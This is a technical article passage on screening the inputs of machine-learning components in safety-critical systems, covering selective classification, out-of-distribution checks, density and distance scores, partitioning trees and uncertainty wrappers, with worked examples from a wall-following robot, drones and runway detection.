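# Screening the Inputs of Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems

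## What an input screen does, and why a model's own confidence is not enough

An input screen is a component that decides, for each input, whether a larger system may act on a machine-learning model's prediction. Engineers build screens for vehicles, aircraft, robots and industrial plants, where a wrong prediction can hurt someone and where models are right far more often on some inputs than on others. The screen computes a number from measurable properties of the input. If the number meets a threshold, the system may use the prediction; otherwise, a simpler fallback takes over. Researchers also call input screens rejectors, runtime monitors or safety monitors. A "safety filter" in control engineering is a different device that changes a system's actions.

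One example is the SCITOS G5, a small robot with 24 ultrasound sensors in a ring around its waist. UCI's *Wall-Following Robot Navigation Data* (2010) contains 5,456 sets of readings from this robot, recorded at nine sets a second over about ten minutes as it followed the walls of a room clockwise for four rounds. Each set has one of four labels: move forward, slight right turn, sharp right turn or slight left turn. A classifier trained on this data takes in 24 distances and outputs a steering command.

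Each distance is a feature, meaning one measured or computed property of an input. The input space is the set of all possible inputs and has one dimension for each feature, so here it has 24 dimensions, and every set of readings is a point in it. Suppose the screen gives each point a score between 0 and 1, high where the training data were plentiful, and the designers set the threshold, the value a score must reach for acceptance, at 0.6. (All the numbers in this illustration are invented.) The robot rolls along a straight wall like those of the training room, and the readings score 0.8. The screen accepts them, the classifier outputs "move forward", and the command reaches the motor controller, which is the safety-relevant function because it can drive the robot into something. Someone then parks a trolley on the robot's open side. The readings are now short on both sides at once, a combination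 missing from the ten minutes of training data, and they score 0.1. The screen rejects them, so no command from the classifier reaches the motors, and the fallback acts instead, in this case by stopping the robot.

Over a longer run of 1,000 inputs, the classifier alone would get 50 wrong. The screen accepts 800 inputs, and the classifier gets 16 of those wrong. Coverage, the share of inputs accepted, is 800/1,000, or 80%. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, is 16/800, or 2%, compared with 5% without the screen. The 200 rejected inputs contain the other 34 errors, but also 166 correct predictions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures, each a share of all inputs: safety gain (errors removed), here 3.4%; residual hazard (errors let through), 1.6%; and availability cost (correct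 predictions rejected), 16.6%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the standard formal version in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), where f is the classifier and g equals 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one. Coverage is the expected value of g over the distribution of inputs. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other to show the available trade-offs. Neither figure means much alone. A screen that rejects everything lets no errors through, but its selective risk is undefined rather than zero. Both figures also depend on the stream of inputs, so the same robot with the same screen would have different coverage and selective risk in another building.

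### The reject option and "safe fail"

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of classifiers that can withhold a prediction back to 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman. Chow's rule weighs the penalty for an error against the penalty for a rejection. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) connects this idea to a much older engineering practice, "safe fail", which is one of the four general safety strategies it lists. Under safe fail, a system stays safe when it fails at its intended job. Electrical fuses, dead man's switches on trains and safety valves on boilers all follow this strategy. The counterpart in machine learning is the reject option, where the model gives no prediction and a human operator typically examines the case.

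That last step needs time. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out that on a scale of milliseconds, the only option is something like a dead man's switch that halts operations in a reasonable manner. The wall-following robot gets a new set of readings every 111 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to label the rejected ones as they arrive.

Unlike a fuse, which responds to the current that does the damage, a screen cannot respond to the error itself, because nobody knows at the moment of use whether the prediction is wrong. It has to use a proxy, and the obvious candidate is the model's own confidence. For a neural network, that usually means the largest probability produced by softmax, a function that turns the network's raw class scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

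### Overlapping classes and empty regions

A model can be unreliable in a region of the input space for two different reasons, and its confidence is a decent guide to only one of them. Hendrickx and colleagues call rejecting inputs for these reasons ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

Ambiguity means that the model cannot recover the right answer from the features even where it has examples, so more data of the same sort does not fix it. One cause is that the features leave out something the model needs. On the robot task, UCI notes that classifiers generally improve when they have some short-term memory of past readings, which suggests that one set of 24 distances does not always determine the right command. Another cause is that the type of model is too simple. Linear classifiers, for example, cannot learn this task well enough to avoid collisions.

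An input is novel if the training data contained few or no examples like it. Such inputs occur because no training set contains every situation, sensors break, surroundings change, and people sometimes construct inputs to mislead a model.

A classifier's confidence tracks ambiguity because of where training places its decision boundaries, the surfaces in the input space where the predicted class changes. Where training data is plentiful, a boundary tends to lie where examples of different classes overlap, so an input near it is hard to classify and its class probabilities are close to even. Varshney explains that being far from a boundary indicates that a prediction is probably right only where training data fixed the boundary's position. Where there was no data, the model's inductive bias (the assumptions built into its type) determines where the boundary lies, and distance from it is "fairly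 meaningless".

Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, demonstrated the failure on a version of the robot task simple enough to plot. They kept two features, the shortest distance in a 60-degree arc at the front and the shortest in a 60-degree arc on the left, and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict whether the robot was turning sharply right. The training samples filled only a small part of the plane, but the classifier assigned very high probabilities well outside that part. Its accuracy was almost 100% on the training samples and 66% on test samples from elsewhere, where random guessing would score 50%. Because the training samples did not represent the test samples, the 66% illustrates the failure but does not estimate how often a deployed robot would encounter it. A confidence threshold would still have given little protection,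 because the classifier was highly confident across much of the area without training samples.

Neural networks have the same weakness. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type, are piecewise linear, which means that within each piece of the input space, the raw class scores change at a constant rate as the input moves. Suppose the leading class is ahead of its only rival by 0.5, which softmax turns into a probability of 62%. If the input moves in a direction that widens the lead to 5, the probability rises above 99%, though there is no more evidence for that class than before. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that such networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. It also offers a partial remedy for bounded inputs such as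 images, a training method that lowers confidence away from the data while keeping the error on the original task about the same.

Even on ordinary data, a model's confidence can differ from its accuracy. In Gu and Easwaran's experiments on the full 24-sensor task, the neural network's predictions with at least 90% confidence had an average confidence of 97.0%, but only 92.5% of them were right. A Gaussian process, which estimates uncertainty in a more principled way, was underconfident. Its predictions with at least 60% confidence had an average confidence of 70.3%, but 97.5% of them were right. A confidence threshold of 0.9 may therefore correspond to different accuracy in different models.

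Recalibration rescales the confidences until they match the observed accuracy, but it does little to fix this problem for a screen. A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so a screen set to accept 80% of inputs accepts the same ones after any rescaling that keeps that order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, confirmed that temperature scaling, a popular one-parameter recalibration method, improved calibration but not ranking. They also found that a shift in the data causes a further loss in performance.

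Confidence can still be useful when inputs resemble the training data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared softmax confidence with a score based on an input's distance from the typical internal features of its predicted class. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a network with 92.92% test accuracy. Each score was measured by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct prediction, for which chance is 0.5. Confidence reached 0.923 and distance 0.822, and adding distance to the confidence signals made them worse. The study covers one network, one training run and one simple kind of distance. Its main restriction is that every test image came from the same source as the training images. The errors that remain on such images are largely hard cases, which confidence ranks well. Gu and Easwaran accordingly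 keep confidence for classification, but accept a prediction only if both its confidence and a separate score for the amount of nearby training data (from a partitioning tree) reach their thresholds.

### Three domains that are easy to confuse

"Where the model works" can mean at least three different sets of inputs. Dario and colleagues distinguish them using the task of finding a runway in a camera image during landing.

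The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which the system is specified to work. Engineers write it down in advance. For the runway task, it requires, among other things, clear daylight, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft inside a landing cone that extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and 4 degrees to either side.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. This depends on the training data, which may not match the specification. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in LARD, a public runway dataset, against the landing cone and found that only 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside it. They removed the rest before training.

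*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the model scope as the set of inputs x for which a particular model's output f(x) equals the true answer. A model with different weights has a different scope, even if it was trained on the same images. The scope can't be determined during operation because that would require the true answers, so every screen approximates it.

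The mismatches are easiest to see with single images:

| Runway image | In the ODD? | In-distribution? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 6 degrees to the side of the approach path | No | No, once such images are out of the training set | Irrelevant: the system should not operate here |
| Correct approach, slightly defocused camera, runway found | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct approach, heavy sensor noise, runway missed | Yes | No | No |
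| Correct approach, sharp image, box drawn in the wrong place | Yes | Yes | No |

A screen may not be able to check every condition in the written ODD. The written ODD excludes fog, but the ODD check in the runway experiment could not detect it because the data recorded the aircraft's position and attitude, not the weather. A check on the image's appearance had to detect fog instead.

Out-of-distribution detection differs from error detection in the cases shown in the table's second and last rows, though much research treats the two as the same. Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by simulating a perfect detector, one that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every other. They tried it on 27 test sets with two network architectures. The detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes of object, but even then the median share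 of model errors it caught was below 93%. The share was lower when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, and for those images the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

It is also unclear where the distribution ends. One of their networks classified 93.7% of its original test images correctly, 80.4% when their brightness was doubled, and 55.2% when it was tripled. Someone has to choose where along that scale an image stops counting as in-distribution. With labelled test data, we can instead check whether each classification is correct, which is a good reason to judge a screen by the errors it catches.

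### Checks before the model runs, and checks after

A screen can check an input before the model processes it, or examine what the model does with it. Dario and colleagues put ODD checks and out-of-distribution checks in the first group. These checks use properties of the image, such as brightness or saturation, and data from other sensors, such as satellite positioning. They classify any check that uses the model's internal states or output, including its confidence, as a check on the model scope. They argue that an unusual internal state could result from an unusual image or from the model processing a normal image incorrectly, and that the internal state alone is not enough to determine which.

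*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division in guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, which lists the input, the internal representation and the output as separate things to monitor. The paper uses "out of model scope" in a narrower sense, for images in which the network's internal features lack the runway structure that its predictions rely on. Its detector separated images with a runway from images without one very well, but that is easier than separating right predictions from wrong ones.

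Hendrickx and colleagues note that a filter that checks inputs first works with any model, can be added to an existing one, saves computation by not running the model on rejected inputs, and makes clear why a prediction was or was not made. In their account, such a filter usually handles only novelty, because it has no information about the model and can only compare an input with the training data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They find that input checks work well where the operating conditions are clearly defined and the model is reliably free of errors within them, and less well elsewhere. Checks on internal states get closer to the model's real weaknesses, but researchers have not agreed on which layer of a network to monitor. Output checks require almost no computation, but their performance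 seems to drop when they must detect actual errors and not just unfamiliar inputs.

Designers can, however, fit an input filter to a record of the model's past failures, so that the filter responds to the conditions in which that model tends to go wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe such a filter for autonomous cars. It was trained on earlier disengagements, when the automated system gave up control, and predicted later ones from the camera images and the state of the car.

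## Rejecting inputs from regions with little training data

Many input screens use the amount of training data near an input as a proxy for the model's reliability there, because a new system always has training data but has no record of past failures. These screens differ mainly in how they measure nearness.

### One range per feature

The simplest version gives each feature an allowed range and rejects any input with a value outside its range. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built such a screen for a drone that searched a landing site for people with a downward-facing camera. Using their training data and engineering judgement, they allowed altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. They then made twelve test flights,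 with mannequins in place of people, and labelled 587 of the images. Across these images, 74% of the model's detections were right and it found 51% of the mannequins. Among those taken within every range, the figures were 96% and 87%. On six of the flights, the team deliberately went outside a range, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees, so the size of the gain depends partly on the test plan. Torens and colleagues do not report how many images the ranges excluded.

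Ranges for altitude and speed are easy to write down. Images are harder, because almost any pixel can take almost any value in a perfectly normal picture. The drone's second screen therefore reduced each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey level divided by the maximum, 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, also divided by its maximum.
- Entropy measures how evenly the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels. If p(i) is the share of pixels at level i, entropy is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8. Low contrast gives low entropy.
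- Edge amount is the share of pixels at which a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in grey level, gives a value of at least 25.

For each property, the team fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the values from the training images. They then looked for the quantile beyond which there were too few training images to trust the model. Dario and colleagues used the same four properties for their runway images. They set limits that excluded, for example, the most extreme 1% of values, and rejected an image if any property fell outside its limits.

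The screen usually rejects more normal inputs as features are added. Suppose each feature's range excludes 1% of normal inputs, independently of the others. With four features, the screen accepts 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, of normal inputs and rejects about 4%. It would reject 21% with the wall-following robot's 24 sensors and 39% with 50 features. Real features are rarely independent, so the total may differ. If the same inputs fall outside every range, it stays at 1%, and if no input falls outside more than one range, 50 features reject 50%.

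With 50 independent features, keeping the total at 4% means each range can exclude only about 0.08% of normal inputs. That is eight images in 10,000, so each limit depends on a few unusual images, or on how well the fitted curve matches the data in the tail. The calculation also assumes that normal inputs in service resemble the training data. In the runway test, whose runways were not in the training data, the four-property check rejected 19% of the uncorrupted images.

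A range check can detect only changes in the features it measures. For the drone's last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the view. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge amount was at most 0.01 in every blurred image, compared with at least 0.1 in every clear one. A screen that checked only the first three properties would have been unlikely to reject the blurred images.

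A more basic weakness is that checking each reading against its own range misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, the trolley parked on the robot's open side produces a new combination of readings. If each of the 24 sensors gave a short reading at some moment during training, every reading is within its range and the check accepts the input.

One remedy, which Torens and colleagues also use, is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, accounting for how the features vary together. Suppose two normally distributed features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95, so they are nearly always high or low together. A range check that rejects 1% of a feature's values has limits at ±2.58, so the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass the checks on each feature. Their Mahalanobis distances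 are 2.0 and 12.6. A cutoff of 3.0, which accepts about 99% of such data, accepts the first point and rejects the second.

Scoring an input by its distance from the mean of the training data works well when the data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If they form a ring, the empty center of the ring has a distance of zero, which is the best possible score.

### A tree that separates real data from imaginary data

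Gu and Easwaran designed their Feature Space Partitioning Tree for data of any shape. It divides the input space into boxes and scores each box for the training data inside it. The boundaries are readable (for example, "front distance below 0.9 metres and left distance above 1.5 metres"), so engineers can see where data are missing and collect more. *Safety Assurance for Machine Learning in CPS*, a web page from their laboratory, the CPS Research Group, explains where such a screen belongs in the group's architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, conservative one and uses a fast decision module to switch between them.

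The construction treats density as a classification problem. It assumes a second set of imaginary points, spread evenly across the input space from the smallest to the largest training value of each feature. A classifier that learns to tell real samples from imaginary points will label dense regions "real" and sparse regions "imaginary". Generating the imaginary points would be impractical in many dimensions, since a grid with ten points per feature has 100 points for two features and 10²⁴ for the robot's 24. A decision tree can be trained without generating them. Each time it splits a box in two at some value of one feature, the algorithm needs only the share of the box's imaginary points that falls in each part. Because the points are evenly spread, this equals the part's share of the box's length along that feature.

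To choose a cut, the tree uses the Gini index, a measure of how mixed a box is. If a share p of the points in a box is real, the index is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a box with only one kind of point. The best cut is the one that most reduces the average index of the two parts, weighted by the number of points in each. If the left part gets a share c of the real samples and a share s of the side's length, this average is

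cs/(c + s) + (1 − c)(1 − s)/(2 − c − s).

If 90% of the samples lie in the first 30% of the range, a cut at that point gives an index of 0.225 + 0.0875 = 0.3125, a gain of 0.1875 from the starting value of 0.5. If the samples are evenly spread, c equals s everywhere and no cut gains anything. Between two neighbouring samples, the index is always lowest at one end of the gap, so the algorithm only has to try positions at a training value or just short of one.

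The starting value is always 0.5 because the algorithm gives the real and imaginary points equal total weight before every cut. Without this reset, a very small box would contain almost no imaginary points, so further cuts would barely change the index. In many dimensions, this would happen after only a few cuts. The drawback of the reset is that the index reflects only how unevenly a box's samples are distributed, not how many there are, so the score has to account for their number.

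The algorithm should stop cutting a box once the samples in it are spread roughly evenly. A gain near zero suggests this but doesn't prove it. If the samples fill two diagonally opposite quarters of a square, a cut through the middle puts half of them on each side and gains nothing, even though the next cut would separate the full quarters from the empty ones. The algorithm therefore counts successive cuts with negligible gain, resets the count when a cut helps, and stops when the count passes a limit. The limit can be higher for boxes with many samples.

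The tree also multiplies each gain by the importance of the feature, which Gu and Easwaran estimate with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), and by the fraction of the feature's full range that the box still spans. The first factor favors cuts on features that matter to the prediction, and the second discourages cutting any one feature into very narrow intervals.

Each finished box gets the score

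S = Σ f × n / (n + w × E),

where the sum runs over the features, f is the feature's importance, n is the number of training samples in the box, and w is the fraction of the feature's range that the box spans. E is a constant, which the experiments set to the total number of training samples divided by the number of features. Take 4,000 samples and two features, with importance 0.7 for the front distance and 0.3 for the left distance, so that E is 2,000. (The numbers are invented.)

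| Box | Samples | Front range spanned | Left range spanned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 0.7 × 1,000/1,200 + 0.3 × 1,000/1,400 = 0.80 |
| Sparse | 20 | 50% | 60% | 0.7 × 20/1,020 + 0.3 × 20/1,220 = 0.02 |

The score reflects the total amount of data in a box as well as its density. A tiny box with 20 samples that spans 1% of each range scores 0.50, although its samples are four times as dense as those in the first box, because it has less data in total. After a final rescaling to between 0 and 1, the scores only rank the boxes. They do not estimate error rates, so a score of 0.80 does not mean 80% accuracy.

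At run time, the screen finds an input's box with a few comparisons and looks up the score. For regression, it accepts the prediction if the score reaches a threshold. For classification, the model's confidence must also reach its own threshold, since a dense box can contain a boundary between classes. In sparse boxes, the screen rejects predictions even when they happen to be correct. A range check would also help, because a tree assigns every input to some box, and a reading far beyond the training data would otherwise receive the score of the outermost box.

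### What the tree achieved in 2019

Gu and Easwaran tested the tree on two regression tasks: predicting the silica content of iron ore from 22 features of a processing plant, and predicting a torque in a robot arm from the positions, velocities and accelerations of its seven joints. Rejecting the inputs with the lowest scores reduced both the average and the largest error.

The classification results also show how much rejecting inputs reduces coverage. One task used data from the 24-sensor robot, and the other was to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 features of a microscope image. The table below gives the share accepted among inputs that had already passed the confidence threshold, so coverage of all inputs would be lower.

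| Task, model and confidence threshold | Tree threshold | Share accepted | Accuracy, accepted | Accuracy, rejected by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, neural network, 0.90 | none | 100% | 92.5% | |
| | 0.60 | 55% | 93.0% | 91.8% |
| | 0.90 | 14% | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| Robot, support vector machine, 0.90 | none | 100% | 96.0% | |
| | 0.60 | 56% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| | 0.90 | 15% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
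| Breast cancer, neural network, 0.80 | none | 100% | 89.2% | |
| | 0.20 | 75% | 91.6% | 82.1% |
| | 0.40 | 48% | 90.7% | 87.9% |
| | 0.60 | 26% | 92.6% | 88.1% |

Screening only slightly improves the accuracy of the robot's neural network. Out of 1,000 confident predictions, 75 are wrong. With a tree threshold of 0.60, the screen accepts 550 of them, and about 39 of those are wrong. Rejecting 450 at random would have left about 41 errors. Even if all 5,456 recorded readings had served as test data, the difference in accuracy between the accepted and rejected groups would be less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The support vector machine's accuracy rises by 0.7 points and then falls slightly below where it started. Raising the neural network's confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, without the tree, gave 94.7% accuracy, though the paper does not report how much this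 reduced coverage.

The breast cancer result is better. Out of 1,000 confident predictions, the 250 with the lowest tree scores contained about 45 of the 108 errors, compared with the 27 expected in a random 250. A stricter threshold then lowered accuracy before raising it again. On the robot task, with a confidence threshold of 0.60, the Gaussian process's accuracy rose from 97.5% to 98.9% at 52% acceptance and to 100% at 12% acceptance.

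The test design explains some of the weakness. Gu and Easwaran drew their test samples at random from the same datasets as the training samples. The robot's readings followed one another so quickly that most test readings probably had a nearly identical reading in the training set, and few inputs came from the empty regions the tree is meant to detect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the tree would handle a parked trolley. It suggests that, on familiar inputs, differences in the amount of training data predict errors only weakly.

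### Distance and density scores

Other screens measure the distance from an input to the training samples directly instead of using boxes. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) describes several versions based on the five nearest training samples, such as the distance to the fifth or the average distance to all five. Another version averages the five vectors from the input to these neighbours and uses the length of the result. This length is small when the input is in the middle of its neighbours, because the vectors largely cancel out, and larger at the edge of the data, where they point in similar directions.

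Khurshid and colleagues were motivated by vaccine production at GSK, where a model predicts the yield of a batch from fermenter readings such as dissolved oxygen, pressure and temperature. In a comparison of eight methods on five public datasets, their own performed best. It uses a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. The method runs the network 1,000 times on the same input and measures how much the outputs vary. They consider scores that use the model to be more powerful than scores that use the input alone.

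A distance score can also take the model's prediction into account. *Uncertainty Estimation based on Geometric Separation* (Chouragui, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) compares the distance from the input to the nearest training sample of the predicted class with the distance to the nearest sample of any other class. The "fast separation" score is the second distance minus the first, divided by two. If the distances are 2 and 6, the score is (6 − 2)/2 = 2. The input could move by less than 2 in any direction and still be closer to the predicted class than to any other. If the distances are reversed, the score is −2, a warning that the nearest training sample belongs to a different class from the one predicted.

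Fast separation measures ambiguity, not novelty. An input at distances of 102 and 106 also scores 2, although it is far from all the training data. A screen that used fast separation would therefore need a second check for unfamiliar inputs, as a confidence threshold does.

Chouragui and colleagues converted separation into a confidence by measuring the accuracy at each separation value on a held-out fifth of the data and fitting a curve that never decreases. They then compared the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy with the gap left by standard recalibration. For a random forest that classified traffic signs, the gap was 0.37 percentage points, against 2.55 for the same kind of curve fitted to the forest's own confidence. For a convolutional neural network on the same signs, the two gaps were practically the same, at 0.37 and 0.38. On tabular data, the results were mixed.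 These figures measure calibration, not how well the method orders inputs, which is what a screen needs.

Distance scores also take memory and computing time, because the device has to store the training data and search it for every input. Shrinking the images or replacing the samples with a smaller number of cluster centres greatly reduced this load. On a desktop computer, these shortcuts allowed several hundred estimates a second with little loss of calibration on most datasets.

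Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar two images are, since shifting an image slightly can change most of its pixels without changing its content. Designers often measure distance in a learned representation instead, which is the list of numbers that an inner layer of a neural network computes from the image. They can use the classifier's own inner layer, or train a separate network to place examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart. Gu and Easwaran consider their tree suitable only for tables with few columns, and recommend using it with learned features for images. Their group later used a different method for driving images, combining optic flow (the apparent motion between frames) with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of its training data.

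A learned representation may discard the features that make a new input unusual, because the network keeps what it needed for its training task. It also does not guarantee a good ordering of errors, as the ShiftGuard comparison with softmax confidence showed.

Density estimation is an alternative to using the nearest few samples. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, first rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then place a small dome, called a kernel, on each training sample and add the domes up. The height of the sum at an input is its estimated density. Suppose there are four samples at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 5, with domes that reach 1 unit to each side. An input at 0.2 has a density of 0.55, one at 5 has 0.19, and one at 2.5 has zero. The distance to the nearest sample is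 zero at both 0.2 and 5, even though the sample at 5 is an outlier. Density estimation also works for several separate clusters, and for the ring, whose empty middle has a low Mahalanobis distance.

This approach is already in use. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes models for 33 properties of materials, each of which comes with density cutoffs. Two labels on every new prediction show whether the input is inside the region where errors are acceptable and whether it is inside the region where the model's error bars are reliable.

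### When more data does not mean fewer errors

All of these scores rely on the assumption that a model makes fewer or smaller errors where it had more training data. Gu and Easwaran illustrate this with a neural network trained on 40 samples of a sine curve between 0 and 5 and ten between 10 and 15. The network fitted the curve well in the first range and less well in the second, and it was badly wrong between 5 and 10, where it had no samples. Schultz and colleagues found that for most of the models and datasets they tried, including four datasets on materials, test groups in regions where training data was sparse generally had large errors and unreliable error bars.

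The pattern holds for groups of inputs but much less well for single ones. A model can be right about an isolated input by luck, or because the true relationship is simple there. Khurshid and colleagues stress that an input with a good score can still have a larger error than one with a bad score. This matters in a safety-critical system because each accepted input can cause harm on its own. Dense regions can also be ambiguous, for example where two classes overlap. The pattern also depends on the model fitting reasonably well, since a model that always outputs zero is no more accurate where data are plentiful.

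Irrelevant features weaken the scores further. Suppose only two of 24 features affect the right answer, and all 24 are independent with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated inputs are then typically about 6.9 apart. An input that matches a training sample on both relevant features but is unrelated to it on the other 22 is typically still about 6.6 away, so the match barely reduces the distance.

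Weighting features by importance, as the tree does, reduces this problem but can create others. A feature can matter in one region and not in others, which a single overall weight will not show. The weighting can also be unsafe when a sensor gave nearly the same reading throughout training. Such a sensor could not have helped any prediction, so its estimated importance will be close to zero. A sudden change in its reading may be the clearest sign that the input is new, but it will barely affect the tree's score.

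Every method works less well in high dimensions. Splitting 5,456 samples in half six times leaves about 85 in each box. Six splits can restrict at most six of the robot's 24 sensors, so at least 18 can still take any value. An input can therefore fall in a box with many samples and still be unlike all of them.

Density can also be misleading in high dimensions. For 24 independent features that each follow a standard normal distribution, density is highest where every feature is exactly average. It is more than 100,000 times higher there than at a typical sample, yet almost no samples lie close to that point. A test that rejects only low-density inputs would therefore most readily accept an input that practically never occurs. Some researchers instead accept only inputs whose density is close to that of a typical sample. This test also works on batches of inputs.

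### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

More data and better estimates would ease many of these problems, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that holds even if the density is known exactly. Researchers had found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs failed to flag pictures of house numbers as unusual. Many blamed inaccurate models, but Le Lan and Dinh point to how density itself works.

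Density is probability per unit of space, so it changes when the units change. Suppose readings from the robot's front sensor have a density of 0.4 per metre at 0.5 metres and 0.1 per metre at 2 metres. The software could instead record the logarithm or the reciprocal of the distance without losing any information.

| Recorded quantity | Density at 0.5 metres | Density at 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
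| Distance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Natural logarithm of distance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Closeness (1/distance) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.15, the screen would reject the reading at 2 metres in the first case, neither reading in the second, and the reading at 0.5 metres in the third. The robot, the room and the readings are the same in all three cases. In general, the new density at a point equals the old density divided by the factor by which the new coordinates stretch the space there.

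Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give inputs almost any densities. Their first proposition covers any density that is positive everywhere on a convex space (one without holes or dents). For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, there is a reversible change of coordinates after which the density of every input equals its score. The change used in the proof alters only one coordinate, stretching it where the density is too high and squeezing it where the density is too low. A designer could therefore obtain any ranking of inputs, including the exact reverse of the original one.

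Using a standard shape for the data, such as a normal distribution, does not remove the ambiguity in two or more dimensions. The second proposition shows that, for any two points inside the space, some reversible change of coordinates swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

These transformations are artificial, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely distort features to mislead a screen. But cameras and image processing also apply transformations, which nobody chose with screening in mind. A density score therefore always depends on an assumption about which units are right. An engineer can defend that assumption for an altitude in metres, but it is hard to see how anyone would defend it for the 500th number in a network's inner layer.

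Euclidean distances change with the coordinates, as do the box widths in the partitioning tree. An exact quantile check on a single feature picks out the same readings as the most extreme 1% whether the software records distance, its logarithm or closeness, because relabelling the axis does not alter the share of the data beyond a limit. A fitted curve keeps this property only approximately. The quantile check, the crudest of these screens, is therefore the least sensitive to the choice of coordinates, but it depends heavily on which features the designer picked.

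Another option is to use the ratio of the training data's density to that of a background distribution, which describes how unfamiliar inputs would be spread. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, someone has to guess how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. The tree's imaginary points represent one such guess, that these inputs are equally likely everywhere in the box, in whatever units the sensors use.

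Designers can use labelled data to test whether they chose suitable coordinates. Schultz and colleagues used measured errors to set their density cutoffs, and they calculated density in the same rescaled features that the finished screen uses. If the coordinates were badly chosen, low density would not predict large errors, and designers would see this before anyone relied on the screen.

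## Rejecting inputs by readable rules about conditions linked to errors

Designers can also build a screen from the model's errors. They run the model on labelled data, mark each prediction as right or wrong, and look for conditions under which wrong predictions are common. They express these conditions as rules that an engineer can read and question, such as "reject if it is raining and the pedestrian is more than 15 metres away". This approach needs more data than a density score, because every input must come with the correct answer and there must be enough wrong predictions to learn from.

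### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, developed a method of this kind called the uncertainty wrapper. The wrapper is added to a finished model and needs no access to the model's internals. It gives each prediction an uncertainty, meaning the probability that the prediction is wrong. Once someone sets a threshold for this probability, the wrapper can be used to reject inputs.

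In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) trace errors to the model's limits, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope. A decision tree estimates the effect of input quality, and a separate check determines whether the model is being used within its scope.

Developers begin by listing quality factors, which are conditions that could make the model's task harder, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or a long distance to the object. Each factor needs a measurement that will be available in service. For rain, this could come from a rain sensor or from a second neural network trained to recognise rain in the image. The wrapper can therefore use information that the model never receives.

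Next, they train a decision tree to predict from the quality factors whether each of the model's predictions is correct. The tree divides the conditions into boxes, as Gu and Easwaran's partitioning tree does, but its cuts separate right predictions from wrong ones instead of real samples from imaginary points. Each final box, or leaf, groups conditions in which the model has similar error rates.

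The leaves' error rates on the training data are too extreme to use directly, because the algorithm chose the cuts that best separated the errors in that data. The designers therefore recount the errors in each leaf on a calibration set kept out of training. Only the calibration set must contain conditions in the proportions expected in service. Gerber and colleagues varied the weather evenly in their training data so that the tree had enough examples of rare conditions. For calibration, they drew the weather from ten years of recorded observations.

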